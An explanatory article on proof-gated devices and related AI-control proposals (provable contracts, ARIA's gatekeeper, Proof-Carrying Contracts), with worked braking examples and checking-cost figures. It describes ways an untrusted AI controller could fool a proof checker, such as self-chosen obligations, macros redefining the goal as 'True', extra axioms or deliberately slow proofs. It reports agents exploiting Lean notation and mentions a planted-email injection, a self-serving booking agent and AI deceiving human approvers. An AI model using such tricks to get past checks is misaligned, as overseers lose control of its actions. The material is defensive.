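# Devices that act only on proven-safe commands

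## What is a proof-gated device, and where does the idea come from?

A proof-gated device is a machine that carries out a command only after checking a proof that the command meets the machine's safety specification, a precise, formal statement of what must never happen. The machine could be a robot, a vehicle, a machine tool or a valve in a chemical plant. Computer scientists developed the underlying method for software in the 1990s, and since 2023 several AI safety researchers have argued for extending it to machines that AI systems control. The idea is still a proposal. Some prototypes come close, but no complete device appears to be in general use.

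The wheels of a warehouse robot cart turn only when an electronic unit, the motor drive, feeds current to the motor. In an ordinary cart the drive follows any speed command from the software, but in a proof-gated cart it ignores any command that comes without a valid proof that the command is safe. A command to run at full speed into a wall has no effect, whether it came from a bug, a hacker or an AI system with strange goals, because no valid proof for it exists.

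Sensors on the warehouse cart, such as a laser scanner, take readings. Software uses the readings to calculate a state estimate, which covers where the cart is, how fast it is moving and what is around it. The controller is the software that chooses a command based on this estimate, such as "two metres per second for the next tenth of a second", and sends it to the drive. The drive powers the motor, which is the actuator, the part that acts on the world. These steps repeat at a fixed interval called the control cycle.

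A proof about the cart also needs a model, a mathematical description of the cart and its surroundings. Suppose the specification is that the cart never touches the wall, and the model includes the fact that the brakes slow the cart by at least 1 metre per second every second. The wall is 3 metres ahead, the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, and the controller asks to hold that speed for another tenth of a second. The cart will travel 0.2 metres in that time. Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes a distance of v²/2b, which here is at most 2 metres. Since 0.2 + 2 is less than 3, the cart can still stop in time after carrying out the command. This argument becomes a proof when it is written in a formal language, with every line following from the model or from a rule of logic. If the wall were 2.1 metres away, the claim would be false and could not be proved. The obligation is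 the exact statement that must be proved before a given command may run. The proof checker is the small program or circuit that goes through a proof and accepts or rejects it, but does not search for proofs.

For a sum this short the drive could just do the arithmetic, which is roughly what a runtime filter does. Proofs become worth the effort when the argument is long, as it would be for a cart with a swinging load on a curved path between moving forklifts. They also reduce how much the rule writers have to work out in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which designs a similar gate for software agents, illustrates this with a car. It is easy to state that a crash is unsafe but much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to one, and a rulebook of permitted actions has to contain that whole analysis. With a proof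 gate, the specification only has to rule out the crash, and whoever wants the car to accelerate must show that this particular acceleration meets the specification.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols that can be checked in a single pass, but finding one can mean searching an enormous number of strings, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with length. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), the paper that did the most to bring the idea of proof-gating to physical devices, gives the example of Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. A Metamath proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

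Splitting a goal into parts makes a proof easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro calculate that finding two separate proofs of length n takes on the order of 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ tries, compared with 2²ⁿ for one proof twice as long. With n = 20, that means about two million tries instead of about a trillion. The checker's work barely changes, since it reads the same amount of text.

A certificate is any evidence of safety, including a line-by-line proof, that travels with a command and that a program can check. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme's plan from May 2026, gives the Lyapunov function as the standard example. This is a formula whose value, a bit like energy, falls as a system moves, and its existence shows that the system settles down. Finding one for a complicated machine may require training a neural network, but checking a given formula takes far less work.

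Because of this asymmetry, whoever writes a proof need not be trustworthy. Anyone can submit a proof, but only a correct one gets through, and its correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a software agent that arranges a family's holiday. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission, and the gate blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. A planted email then tells the agent to send the family's passport to a stranger, and the gate blocks that too. The gate doesn't detect the greed or the trick. It blocks both actions because the obligation is false in each case and so cannot be proved.

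The gate has to write the obligation itself, from the specification, the model and what it can observe. If the sender wrote it, the cart's controller could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and the gate would let it drive into the wall.

Engineers call the parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold the trusted base. For the cart, that means at least the proof checker, the specification, the model, the state estimate and the wiring that keeps commands from going around the check. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will then have to audit carefully. That seems right, and it makes the word "proof" a little misleading, because the checker can be nearly infallible while the model it relies on is wrong about the floor.

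### Proof-carrying code

The idea began with a problem in operating systems. Some programs would run much faster if they could place their own code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. But the kernel has full control of the computer, so faulty or hostile code there can damage everything else. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that such code should come with a proof that it is safe. They called this proof-carrying code.

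In proof-carrying code, the party that will run the code, called the consumer, first publishes a safety policy, a formal definition of what counts as safe. The producer then compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the consumer a file containing the machine code and the proof. The consumer runs the code only after checking the proof. Necula and Lee stress that this requires no cryptography and no outside authority to vouch for the producer. Tampering with the file in transit will normally break the proof, and if the altered file still passes, the altered code is safe too. Early applications included network packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives.

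Speed was a large part of the appeal. A patent on the method, *Safe to execute verification of software*, lists as an advantage that the consumer adds no safety checks to the code and does no further checking after installing it, so one check before installation covers every later run.

A cart that checks each command gives up some of that advantage, because it has to keep checking proofs for as long as it is moving. The larger difference is in the model. The policies of the 1990s concerned things like type safety, the rule that a program uses each piece of data only in ways that suit its kind. A processor is artificial, and its makers publish an exact account of what each instruction does, but nobody publishes such an account of a warehouse floor.

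### From programs to machines

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who runs the research organisation Beneficial AI Research, extended the idea from code to hardware in 2023. They credit Necula and argue that his 25-year-old idea is worth revisiting because machine learning can now find the proofs, which had always been laborious to write by hand. They also argue that even an AI system nobody understands can supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and that people can check the proof without knowing anything about the system's intentions.

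Tegmark and Omohundro build their proposal on provable contracts and provably compliant hardware. A provable contract is secure hardware that controls an action by checking beforehand that the action complies with a formal specification. The term generalises the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that executes transactions automatically. The paper is a bit loose about provably compliant hardware. The main text defines it as hardware whose operation a provable contract governs, while the glossary defines it as hardware that provably meets a formal specification, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key or a plane that will not fly into buildings.

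A proof-gated device is one case within the 2023 proposal, in which the hardware checks a proof about the command it is about to carry out. The proposal also covers other designs. A plane could meet the glossary's definition with a fixed autopilot that engineers verified once in the factory and that never receives a proof. A provable contract may check a cryptographic signature instead of a proof about the action.

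Their list of machines includes drones, robots, DNA synthesizers and factories. To show how the pieces would work together, they use a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. In their version, the attack would fail at several points. Neither the synthesizer nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety, though critics dispute whether anyone could write the specification for the synthesizer's proof.

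"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that controlling AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level, requires proofs of safety. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every structure that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, the paper reasons, if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

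This is reasonable for a computer with a complete formal description, but it establishes less for a cart. Engineers usually know only that nobody has found a proof yet, not that no proof exists. A sensible model also makes pessimistic assumptions, such as weaker brakes than the cart really has, so a harmless command can lack a proof. And the violation may come from something the model leaves out, so a proof that the cart stops within two metres doesn't help where somebody has spilled oil.

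The remaining argument for proofs concerns adversaries. Tests find the failures that testers thought to look for, and a clever adversary looks for others. That is a good reason to want proofs for dangerous machines, but it doesn't show that they are the only path. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge several unsolved problems, including how to bound the error when a mathematical description stands in for a physical system, build provably valid sensors, and prove that a device will detect tampering. A proof-gated cart would need some answer to each of these.

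### The gatekeeper

The next version came in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. It describes a family of designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must approve any output from the AI system before it can affect the world. Older proposals for "boxing" an AI mostly tried to restrict its channels to the outside, whereas these designs use verification itself as the gate.

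The definition covers more than proof-gated devices. A strict proof would satisfy it, but so would a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, and the guarantee may apply to a whole AI system instead of to each command. Dalrymple and colleagues think that verified sensors and actuators may be feasible even if the most ambitious designs are not, and that they would be useful on their own.

They also include a formula for how the risk of model error accumulates. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a controller proven safe relative to that model will meet its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 100 control cycles a second, the cart goes through 2.88 million steps in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe shift is only about 6 percent. If ε is one in a billion, it is 99.7 percent.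 The actual probability would be higher, because most modelling errors would do no harm. Still, a model that is very reliable for a single decision can provide almost no guarantee over a day's driving.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, uses the word "gatekeeper" for a safeguard that checks proof certificates. The AI system under control may have produced these certificates itself. AI would also help people write the mathematical models and specifications, search for the proofs, and train controllers that are easier to verify. The plan was to finish with a gatekeeper in a working physical or industrial setting. Possible early demonstrations were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. These mostly involve scheduling and allocation, and none involves robots.

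That plan has since changed a good deal. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, but it now focuses on general tools for AI-written proofs and on cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22 million. ARIA dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. Projects from the first call, including one that builds mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end.

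Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, gives two reasons. AI advanced faster than the original plan assumed, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. Neither reason is a technical failure of the gate. The programme still lists control of physical systems among its later ambitions, but it ends in late 2027, and a publicly funded demonstration on real machinery now looks further away than it did in 2024.

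In late 2025, Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* restated the proposal in a form closer to the cart. It described a provable contract as something that receives a proposed action together with a proof, and executes the action if and only if the proof passes verification. The contract sits between an AI system and the software, hardware or networks the system acts on. This description leaves out the signature option from 2023.

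Omohundro also argues against the usual alternative, having a person approve each action, because people are too slow and an AI system could bribe, blackmail or deceive them. He thinks people should use their judgement to write the contract instead. The speed argument is strong for machines with short control cycles, since nobody can approve a hundred motor commands a second, but weaker for a DNA order that can wait overnight.

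Only part of this literature concerns physical devices. Tegmark and Omohundro also want graphics chips that refuse to run uncertified AI programs, and Omohundro would later use provable contracts to encode the rules of negotiations, auctions and elections. *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post about the two men's views, also describes proofs that a piece of hardware has a safe design. Chips that gate computations and smart contracts that gate payments have no actuators, so they are not proof-gated devices in the sense used here. The distinction also matters for security, because warehouse carts and delivery drones operate within reach of other people. Omohundro observes that a large data centre can keep intruders away from its chips with guards and fences, but that a device is much harder to secure once an adversary physically possesses it.

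## How does such a device check a command?

A proof applies to only one state and one statement. In each control cycle, the motor drive of a proof-gated cart therefore has to run a proof checker and also make sure that the state and the statement are the right ones and still apply when current reaches the motor. The sequence below is a proposal, assembled mostly from a design for software agents.

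At the start of a cycle, the drive stores the latest state estimate, say 1.5 metres to the wall at 2 metres per second, under a number such as 417, and publishes both. The controller reads the estimate, chooses a command, finds a proof, and sends back the command, the proof and the number. The drive writes the obligation from the command, the model, the safety specification and its own copy of state 417. It then checks freshness, meaning that state 417 is recent enough and that the drive has not executed another command since. The drive starts the proof checker, with a deadline, only after this check.

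If the checker accepts the proof in time, the drive executes the command for one cycle and discards the proof so that it can't be reused. If the state is stale, the proof is wrong or the checker hasn't finished by the deadline, the drive rejects the command. The cart then brakes to a stop. This is its fallback, the action a device takes when it has no acceptable command.

### Why the drive writes the obligation

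A controller that wrote its own proof obligation could choose one less obviously irrelevant than 2 + 2 = 4. For example, it could prove that a cart with brakes ten times as strong as the real ones has room to accelerate.

The same trick can work even when the drive supplies the statement, if the statement and the proof are both text. A proof file can then change the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a macro that replaces the obligation with "True", which anyone can prove. They cite a case in which AI agents exploited similar changes of notation in a system that accepted proofs in Lean, a programming language also used to write and check proofs.

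*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs that has handled over 500 million requests. A Lean file can compile even if it contains "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), adds its own axiom, or proves a weaker version of the theorem. The paper describes all three as common failures in AI-generated proofs. The service compares each proof with a separately supplied statement and allows only three standard axioms.

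A drive could go further and build the obligation directly in the checker's internal language, using definitions stored in its own memory. Nothing the controller sends could then change what the obligation means.

### The braking example

The cart from the previous section now has better brakes, which slow it by at least b = 2 m/s². It is moving at v = 2 m/s, and the controller commands an acceleration of A = 1 m/s² for one control cycle of T = 0.1 seconds. How far away must the wall be for this command to be safe?

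During the cycle the cart travels vT + AT²/2. At the end its speed is v + AT, and stopping from that speed takes (v + AT)²/(2b). The distance d to the wall has to cover both:

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

With these numbers, a cart that accelerates travels 0.2 + 0.005 metres during the cycle and then needs 2.1²/4 = 1.1025 metres to stop, for a total of 1.3075 metres. Holding the speed steady would need only 1.2 metres. So at 1.25 metres, holding speed can be proven safe but accelerating cannot. Nearly all of the difference comes from the longer braking distance, and only half a centimetre comes from the extra travel during the cycle.

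The inequality is the conclusion of an argument, and a proof has to contain the argument. In differential dynamic logic, a formal language for machines that mix software and motion, the claim about one cycle looks like this:

v ≥ 0 ∧ t = 0 ∧ d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) → [d′ = −v, v′ = A, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T] d ≥ v²/(2b)

The square brackets contain the model, in which the distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, the speed grows at rate A, and a timer t runs for at most T. The whole line means that if the left side is true at the start, the cart still has room to brake at every moment up to T.

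The proof starts by solving the equations of motion. After t seconds the speed is v + At and the remaining distance is d − vt − At²/2, so d ≥ vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2b) must hold at every moment of the cycle. The right side grows with t, so it is enough to check the end of the cycle, where the inequality is exactly the condition assumed on the left side of the claim.

Next comes the braking. While the cart brakes at rate b, the distance to the wall shrinks at rate v, and so does the stopping distance v²/(2b). A cart with enough room when it starts braking therefore has enough room until it stops. (With exact equality it would stop with its bumper against the wall, so a real specification would add a margin.)

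A state with d ≥ v²/(2b) is recoverable, meaning that the fallback can still keep the cart within its specification. Every accepted command starts and ends in a recoverable state, and braking from a recoverable state never leads to an unrecoverable one. By induction, the cart never hits the wall, however many commands it executes.

Only the last line of the proof, 1.5 ≥ 1.3075, depends on the current values. The rest is a general theorem that engineers can prove once and store in the drive. The proof sent with a command can then be short, because it only has to apply the theorem to those values.

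*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a water tank as its running example, which has the same structure as the cart. A controller sets the flow into the tank at least once every ε seconds. If the level is x and the maximum is m, the inflow must be at most (m − x)/ε, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. The rule has no braking term because the flow in the model changes the instant the controller sets it, whereas the cart keeps rolling while it brakes.

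### When the state changes after the check

Lean's official checker takes about 40 milliseconds on a small proof file. At 2 metres per second, the cart covers 8 centimetres in that time, so the state the proof describes is already out of date when the command runs.

The cart keeps moving while the drive checks a command, so the drive can require a proof that allows for the delay. Suppose the cart may hold its speed for up to one more cycle before it starts to accelerate. It then needs another 0.2 metres, or 1.5075 metres in total. If the wall is 1.5 metres away, accelerating immediately can be proven safe, but accelerating with a delay of up to one cycle can't.

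Ciliberto and colleagues account for this in their proof obligations. The sender specifies the state it worked from and an allowance of n control steps, and must prove that the command is safe after any number of steps up to n. A larger allowance leaves more time to find and check the proof but makes safety harder to prove. For the cart, each extra step requires another 20 centimetres of clear floor.

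The command can also change after the check. If software replaces "accelerate at 1" with "accelerate at 3", the drive will execute a command that the proof doesn't cover. The drive must execute the same stored copy that it checked, and the controller must not be able to write to that copy.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

The numbered states and the allowance come from *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026. In the paper, an AI agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through a fixed set of tools, such as tools for paying a merchant or sending a document. A contract lists clauses that must hold at every instant, for example that total spending stays within 2,000 euros. Each tool has a model of every state it might lead to, including states with half-finished payments or changes unrelated to the agent.

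The Airlock derives each obligation from the clauses, the models and what the agent can see. Without the allowance for delay, its core is:

for all states s and s′: if View(s) = v and C(s) and D(i, s, s′), then C(s′)

Here v is what the agent sees, and s is any state that satisfies the clauses C and would look like v to the agent. D is the tool's model, i is the input the agent has chosen, and s′ is any state the model allows while the tool runs. The agent has to prove the call safe in every situation it can't rule out. If the cart's scanner showed only that the wall was between 1.5 and 1.6 metres away, the proof would have to hold at 1.5 metres.

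The obligation also requires the model to allow at least one outcome. Without this requirement, an unsafe command could pass the check because the model didn't cover it. Suppose the cart's model covered accelerations only up to 1 m/s² and the controller commanded 50 m/s². The model would contain no outcome for that command, so the claim that every outcome is safe would be true only because there would be none to check.

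While the agent prepares a call and the checker works on the proof, the Airlock keeps running its own control step, which can wait, correct a problem or wind up the contract. In one example, a company lets an agent run cloud computing jobs on a fixed budget. The clause requires the current bill, plus the charging rate times the time it takes to shut the jobs down, to stay within the budget. This reserve serves the same purpose as the cart's braking distance, because it prevents the agent from spending the money needed to shut the jobs down.

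The main theorem states that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. It rests on four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only true statements.
- The models include everything that can happen to the state, including changes from outside.
- The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and then preserves them.
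- The Airlock runs as specified.

The proof is an induction like the cart's, with each operation starting and ending in a state that satisfies the clauses. The result carries over to the real world only if the recorded state describes the world correctly, the clauses are enough to guarantee what the parties wanted, and the agent can act only through the Airlock.

A public code repository contains the definitions and proofs in Lean, with the assumptions stated explicitly. This makes a mathematical error unlikely, but the proofs can't show that a payment provider or a brake behaves as modeled.

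All the tools in this design are digital. A cart would need several things that the Airlock doesn't have to supply.

Speed is one difficulty for a cart. Ciliberto and colleagues expect requests to take seconds to prepare. If a proof took three seconds, it would have to allow for 30 control cycles, and the cart would need about 7.3 metres of clear floor before it could accelerate. Time also needs stricter treatment, because the allowance counts control steps, not seconds. This matters little for a hotel booking, but a cart keeps moving when a step runs late. An appendix handles pauses between operations by adding a maximum gap to the models, but a cart would also need a guaranteed limit on the length of every step.

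Commands would also have to end by themselves, because the Airlock starts a tool and waits for it to return. "Accelerate" has no natural end, so the drive has to stop it after T.

The largest difference is where the state comes from. Much of what the Airlock reasons about is a record it keeps itself, such as a ledger of payment instructions, and it can prevent anything else from altering that record. The device, however, has to measure its distance to the wall.

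### What the controller sends, and how long it takes to check

A Lean user normally writes a script, a list of instructions for constructing the proof. Lean runs the script and produces a proof term, which spells out the complete argument. The kernel, a program unrelated to an operating system's kernel, then checks the term. de Moura (2026) stresses in *The State of Lean* that the trusted kernel is small and that people can export proofs and check them independently. A proof-gated device could accept scripts, but it would spend most of its time rebuilding the proof. Accepting terms would avoid that work, but terms take up much more space. In the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), one participant points out that a one-line lemma about adding whole numbers exports to 572 lines. The export includes every definition that the lemma depends on, and a device could store those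 in advance.

Other certificates don't use general logic. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution, and some solvers can also supply evidence that none exists. For linear inequalities, the evidence can be a list of multipliers. In the cart's case, the travel during the cycle is at most 0.205 metres, the braking distance is at most 1.1025 metres, and the wall is at least 1.5 metres away. A crash would need travel plus braking distance to exceed the distance to the wall. Multiplying each of these four inequalities by 1 and adding them gives 1.3075 > 1.5, which is false, so the four multipliers, all 1, certify that the cart cannot crash.

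Solver proofs for hard problems in pure logic can be enormous. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples with a solver proof of about 200 terabytes.

A sum-of-squares certificate shows that a formula is never negative by rewriting it as squares plus something that isn't negative. After the cycle of acceleration, the wall is 1.295 metres away and the cart is moving at 2.1 m/s. After t seconds of braking, the distance left is 1.295 − 2.1t + t². The certificate rewrites this as (t − 1.05)² + 0.1925, which is positive for every t. The checker only has to multiply out the square and compare the result with the original formula. If the wall had been 1.3 metres away before the cycle of acceleration, the remainder would have been −0.0075, and no certificate would exist.

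Software often finds such certificates with rounded arithmetic, though, so the identity may hold only approximately. The checker should use exact fractions or require a margin large enough to cover the rounding error.

| What the controller sends | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lean script | usually a page or less | median 0.75 to 1.05 seconds for competition problems on a cloud server (Xin and colleagues) |
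| Lean proof term | 44.5 KB for one small test file | 40 milliseconds with the official kernel, 1.4 with the fastest checker (Lean Kernel Arena) |
| Multipliers for the cart's linear inequalities | 4 numbers | a few multiplications and additions |
| Sum of squares for the cart | 2 numbers | one square to expand |

Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of proof checkers, calculates times from instruction counts. It assumes six billion instructions a second, far more than the chip in a typical motor drive can execute. On a chip that executes 200 million instructions a second, the fastest check in the table would take about 43 milliseconds. Many microcontrollers also have less than 1 MB of memory, while according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"*, the official kernel used 92 MB for this file and one of the most memory-efficient checkers used 5.8 MB. Delivering the 44.5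 KB file could also take too long, because the classic CAN bus, the standard data link inside cars, carries at most one megabit a second and would need more than a third of a second.

The loop that regulates the current in a motor typically runs every 50 to 100 microseconds, a robot arm's joint controller about every millisecond, and the software that plans a vehicle's path perhaps ten times a second. A valve in a chemical plant may need a new command only every second or so. General proof terms could be checked in time for the valve and, with a decent processor, for the planner. They would probably take too long for the motor loop, where only a certificate of a few numbers might be checked in time.

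*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes using Lean as a gate for financial transactions and argues that it is fast enough for real-time use, citing an average of 5 microseconds. That figure is the time to evaluate an access rule on one input, not the time to check a proof.

The deadline also guards against proofs that take too long to check. The time needed to check a Metamath proof is proportional to its length, but a Lean proof can require the kernel to carry out a computation, and even a short file can require a very long one. One 111 KB test file in Lean Kernel Arena takes the official kernel 14 seconds to check, though the fastest checker finishes it in just over a millisecond. A hostile controller could send such files on purpose, so a drive without a time limit would be easy to jam.

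Fast checkers are risky because some entries in the benchmark accept invalid proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running several independent checkers and requiring all of them to accept, so that one sound checker is enough to block an invalid proof. That takes more time, and strict checking is generally slow. Xin and colleagues found that Comparator, a tool that guards against deliberate tampering, took a median of 95.7 seconds, partly because it reloads Lean's libraries and rechecks every definition for each request. A device could avoid much of that delay by keeping a fixed library that it has already checked.

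### Can AI write the proofs?

Writing formal proofs used to be the main obstacle, and AI has removed much of it. Xin and colleagues report that Axiom Math, the company behind their service, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another prover that works at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When its search finds a proof, the system writes the proof to a separate file, rechecks it in Lean and checks which axioms it used. ByteDance's Seed Prover ranks first on lean-eval's public *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, with 45 problems solved. The leaderboard's problems are chosen to be hard but are usually not open.

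Work on real software is closer to what a device needs. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents proved that parts of a widely used data compression library never misuse memory. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system built for teaching.

Both projects also used agents to make the proofs faster to check. In the liblzma project, most of the files the agents worked on became at least 30 percent faster to check, and one repair cut a recurring step from tens of seconds to milliseconds. The xv6 agents sped up checking by spelling out each step instead of calling general-purpose automation that has to search. People rarely write proofs this way because it is tedious, but tedium is not an obstacle for agents. Proofs like these would suit a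 drive because the sender has already done all the searching.

Shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it easier for a device to check. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (2026) describes AI models shortening existing Lean proofs. One 41-line proof about type-checking expressions became a single induction that uses two automated procedures on every case. The new proof is easier to read and maintain, but if the drive received it as a script, the drive would have to run those procedures itself.

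At these costs, having an AI prover work on each command from scratch would be impractical. A cart that gets ten commands a second receives 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. At a dollar a proof, that is $288,000 a shift, and few of the proofs would arrive in time. It makes far more sense for the AI to prove general theorems in advance, like the one about braking, and leave only the numbers to check in each cycle. Ciliberto and colleagues plan something similar, with libraries of proven facts about each tool that an agent can reuse from call to call.

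Cases that no prepared theorem covers are the hardest. A cart with a swinging load might meet a forklift on a path that nobody analysed, and the controller would need a new proof within a fraction of a second. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that no general procedure can settle every obligation, and that a proof may exist but be too hard to find before the allowance runs out. They leave measuring search times, checking times and expired requests to a future evaluation. Until someone measures these on a moving machine, it is hard to say how often a proof-gated cart would stop when its path was safe.

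## How does a proof differ from a signature or a safety filter?

A motor drive can also screen commands without proofs, either by checking a cryptographic signature, which shows who sent a command, or by acting as a runtime filter and calculating for itself whether the command is safe. With a proof, the sender supplies an argument that the command is safe, and the drive checks that argument.

In the braking example, the cart is moving at 2 metres per second and the wall is 1.25 metres away. Because of a bug, the warehouse's own controller orders it to accelerate at 1 m/s². A drive that checks only signatures obeys, since the command comes from the controller. A drive with a runtime filter calculates that the cart would need 1.3075 metres to stop, and brakes. A proof-gated drive requires a proof that the cart will still have room to stop. Because that claim is false, the controller has no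 proof to send, and the cart brakes.

| | Signature | Runtime filter | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Who sent the command, and did anyone alter it? | Does the device's own calculation find the command safe? | Has the sender shown that the command is safe? |
| What people must trust | Everyone and everything that holds the key | The specification, the model, the state estimate and the filter's calculation | The specification, the model, the state estimate, the proof checker and the code that writes the obligation |
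| What a stolen key or a faulty controller can do | Anything the device is capable of | Only what the filter accepts | Only what has a valid proof |
| Computing cost for the device | One short calculation per message | Anything from a line of arithmetic to an optimization in every control cycle | Checking the proof, while the sender does the searching |
| Rules it can enforce | Who may give commands, and how old they may be | Rules the device can settle by itself within a control cycle | Any rule that people can state formally, if the sender finds a proof in time |

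The filter and the proof checker depend on the same specification, model and state estimate. If the engineers overestimated the braking force, both drives can let the cart hit the wall. So a proof doesn't make a device safer than a well-built filter that enforces the same rule. It does let the device accept safe commands that a filter would have to refuse, but many machines have few such commands.

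### Signed commands

MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains how drones and their ground stations authenticate the messages they exchange over the MAVLink protocol. Both ends of a link store the same secret 32-byte key. To sign a command, the sender feeds the key, the message and a timestamp into SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 bits that nobody can predict without knowing the whole input. The sender attaches the first 48 bits to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and drops the message if the results differ. Changing a single digit in "descend to 50 metres" changes the result unpredictably, and a random guess succeeds about once in 281 trillion tries.

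Without forging anything, an attacker could record a genuine "take off" command and resend it an hour later. The timestamps are meant to stop such replays. They count in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015. The receiver drops a message if its timestamp is older than that of the previous message on the same stream, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

If an attacker holds a command back and no newer one gets through, the held command can arrive 59 seconds late and still pass a one-minute limit. The warehouse cart travels 118 metres in that time. The numbered state in a proof-gated drive is stricter because it ties the command to one particular reading of the surroundings.

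None of these checks covers what the command would do. An order to fly into a crowd can have a valid signature, just as an order to land can. It may come from a thief who has copied the key, an operator who made a mistake, or faulty software that holds the key legitimately. The last case is the important one for AI, because a controller that nobody fully trusts still needs the key to do its job, so every harmful command it sends will have a valid signature. MAVLink's key is also shared, so the signature can't show which holder sent the message.

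Real installations also have gaps. PX4, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, leaves signing off by default, according to its guide *MAVLink Message Signing*. It accepts a new key only over a USB cable, so nobody can change the key by radio, but it stores the key on the SD card, and removing the card turns signing off. PX4 also saves its latest timestamp only after a proper shutdown. Most people switch a drone off by disconnecting the battery, which usually leaves the saved timestamp where it was when the key was last set, so an attacker might be able to replay old recordings after a restart. PX4 always accepts three kinds of message unsigned, including collision warnings and reports of nearby aircraft, because the equipment that sends them may not support signing.

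A proof gate would still need a way to check who is giving the commands. A stranger who could send the cart commands with valid proofs could steal it by driving it out of the loading door and into a van, without breaking any safety rule. To prevent this, either the drive must also check a signature, or the specification must include a rule about who may give commands.

### Runtime filters

The Simplex architecture is a filter with a backup controller. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), an advanced controller, which may be impossible to verify, proposes commands. A verified decision module switches to a verified baseline controller when the advanced controller's command might take the system out of the recoverable states. For the cart, the baseline controller just brakes. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision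 module also returns control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable again.

The decision module needs a quick test, and engineers often use a margin. The cart's spare distance is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. While the cart accelerates, its spare distance shrinks at a rate of v(1 + A/b). If the cart has a top speed of 3 m/s and never accelerates at more than 1 m/s², the spare distance shrinks by at most 4.5 metres per second, or 0.45 metres per control cycle, so the module switches to braking whenever less than 0.45 metres is left. This test takes very little computation but is somewhat too strict. At 2 m/s it makes the cart brake if the wall is closer than 1.45 metres, although the cart could safely accelerate at any distance down to 1.3075 metres.

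Fighter jets use a system of this kind, called Auto GCAS, to avoid flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives its backup as an example, a fixed manoeuvre in which the plane rolls and then pulls up. The pilot or the software flying the plane doesn't have to justify any commands, because the system itself calculates when the manoeuvre is about to become necessary.

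#### Control barrier functions

Instead of switching controllers, a filter can correct the command. Engineers pick a function h of the state that is zero or positive as long as the device is safe, and the filter lets h shrink only slowly as it gets close to zero. This h is a control barrier function. For a device whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the usual condition is

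L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u ≥ −γ h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. L_f h is the part that doesn't depend on the command, and L_g h · u is the part the command contributes. The positive constant γ sets how quickly the device may use up its remaining safety margin.

In each control cycle the filter takes the command that the controller wants, u_des, and solves a small optimization problem called a quadratic program:

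minimize ‖u − u_des‖² subject to the condition above and the actuators' limits

The solution is the permitted command closest to the one the controller asked for.

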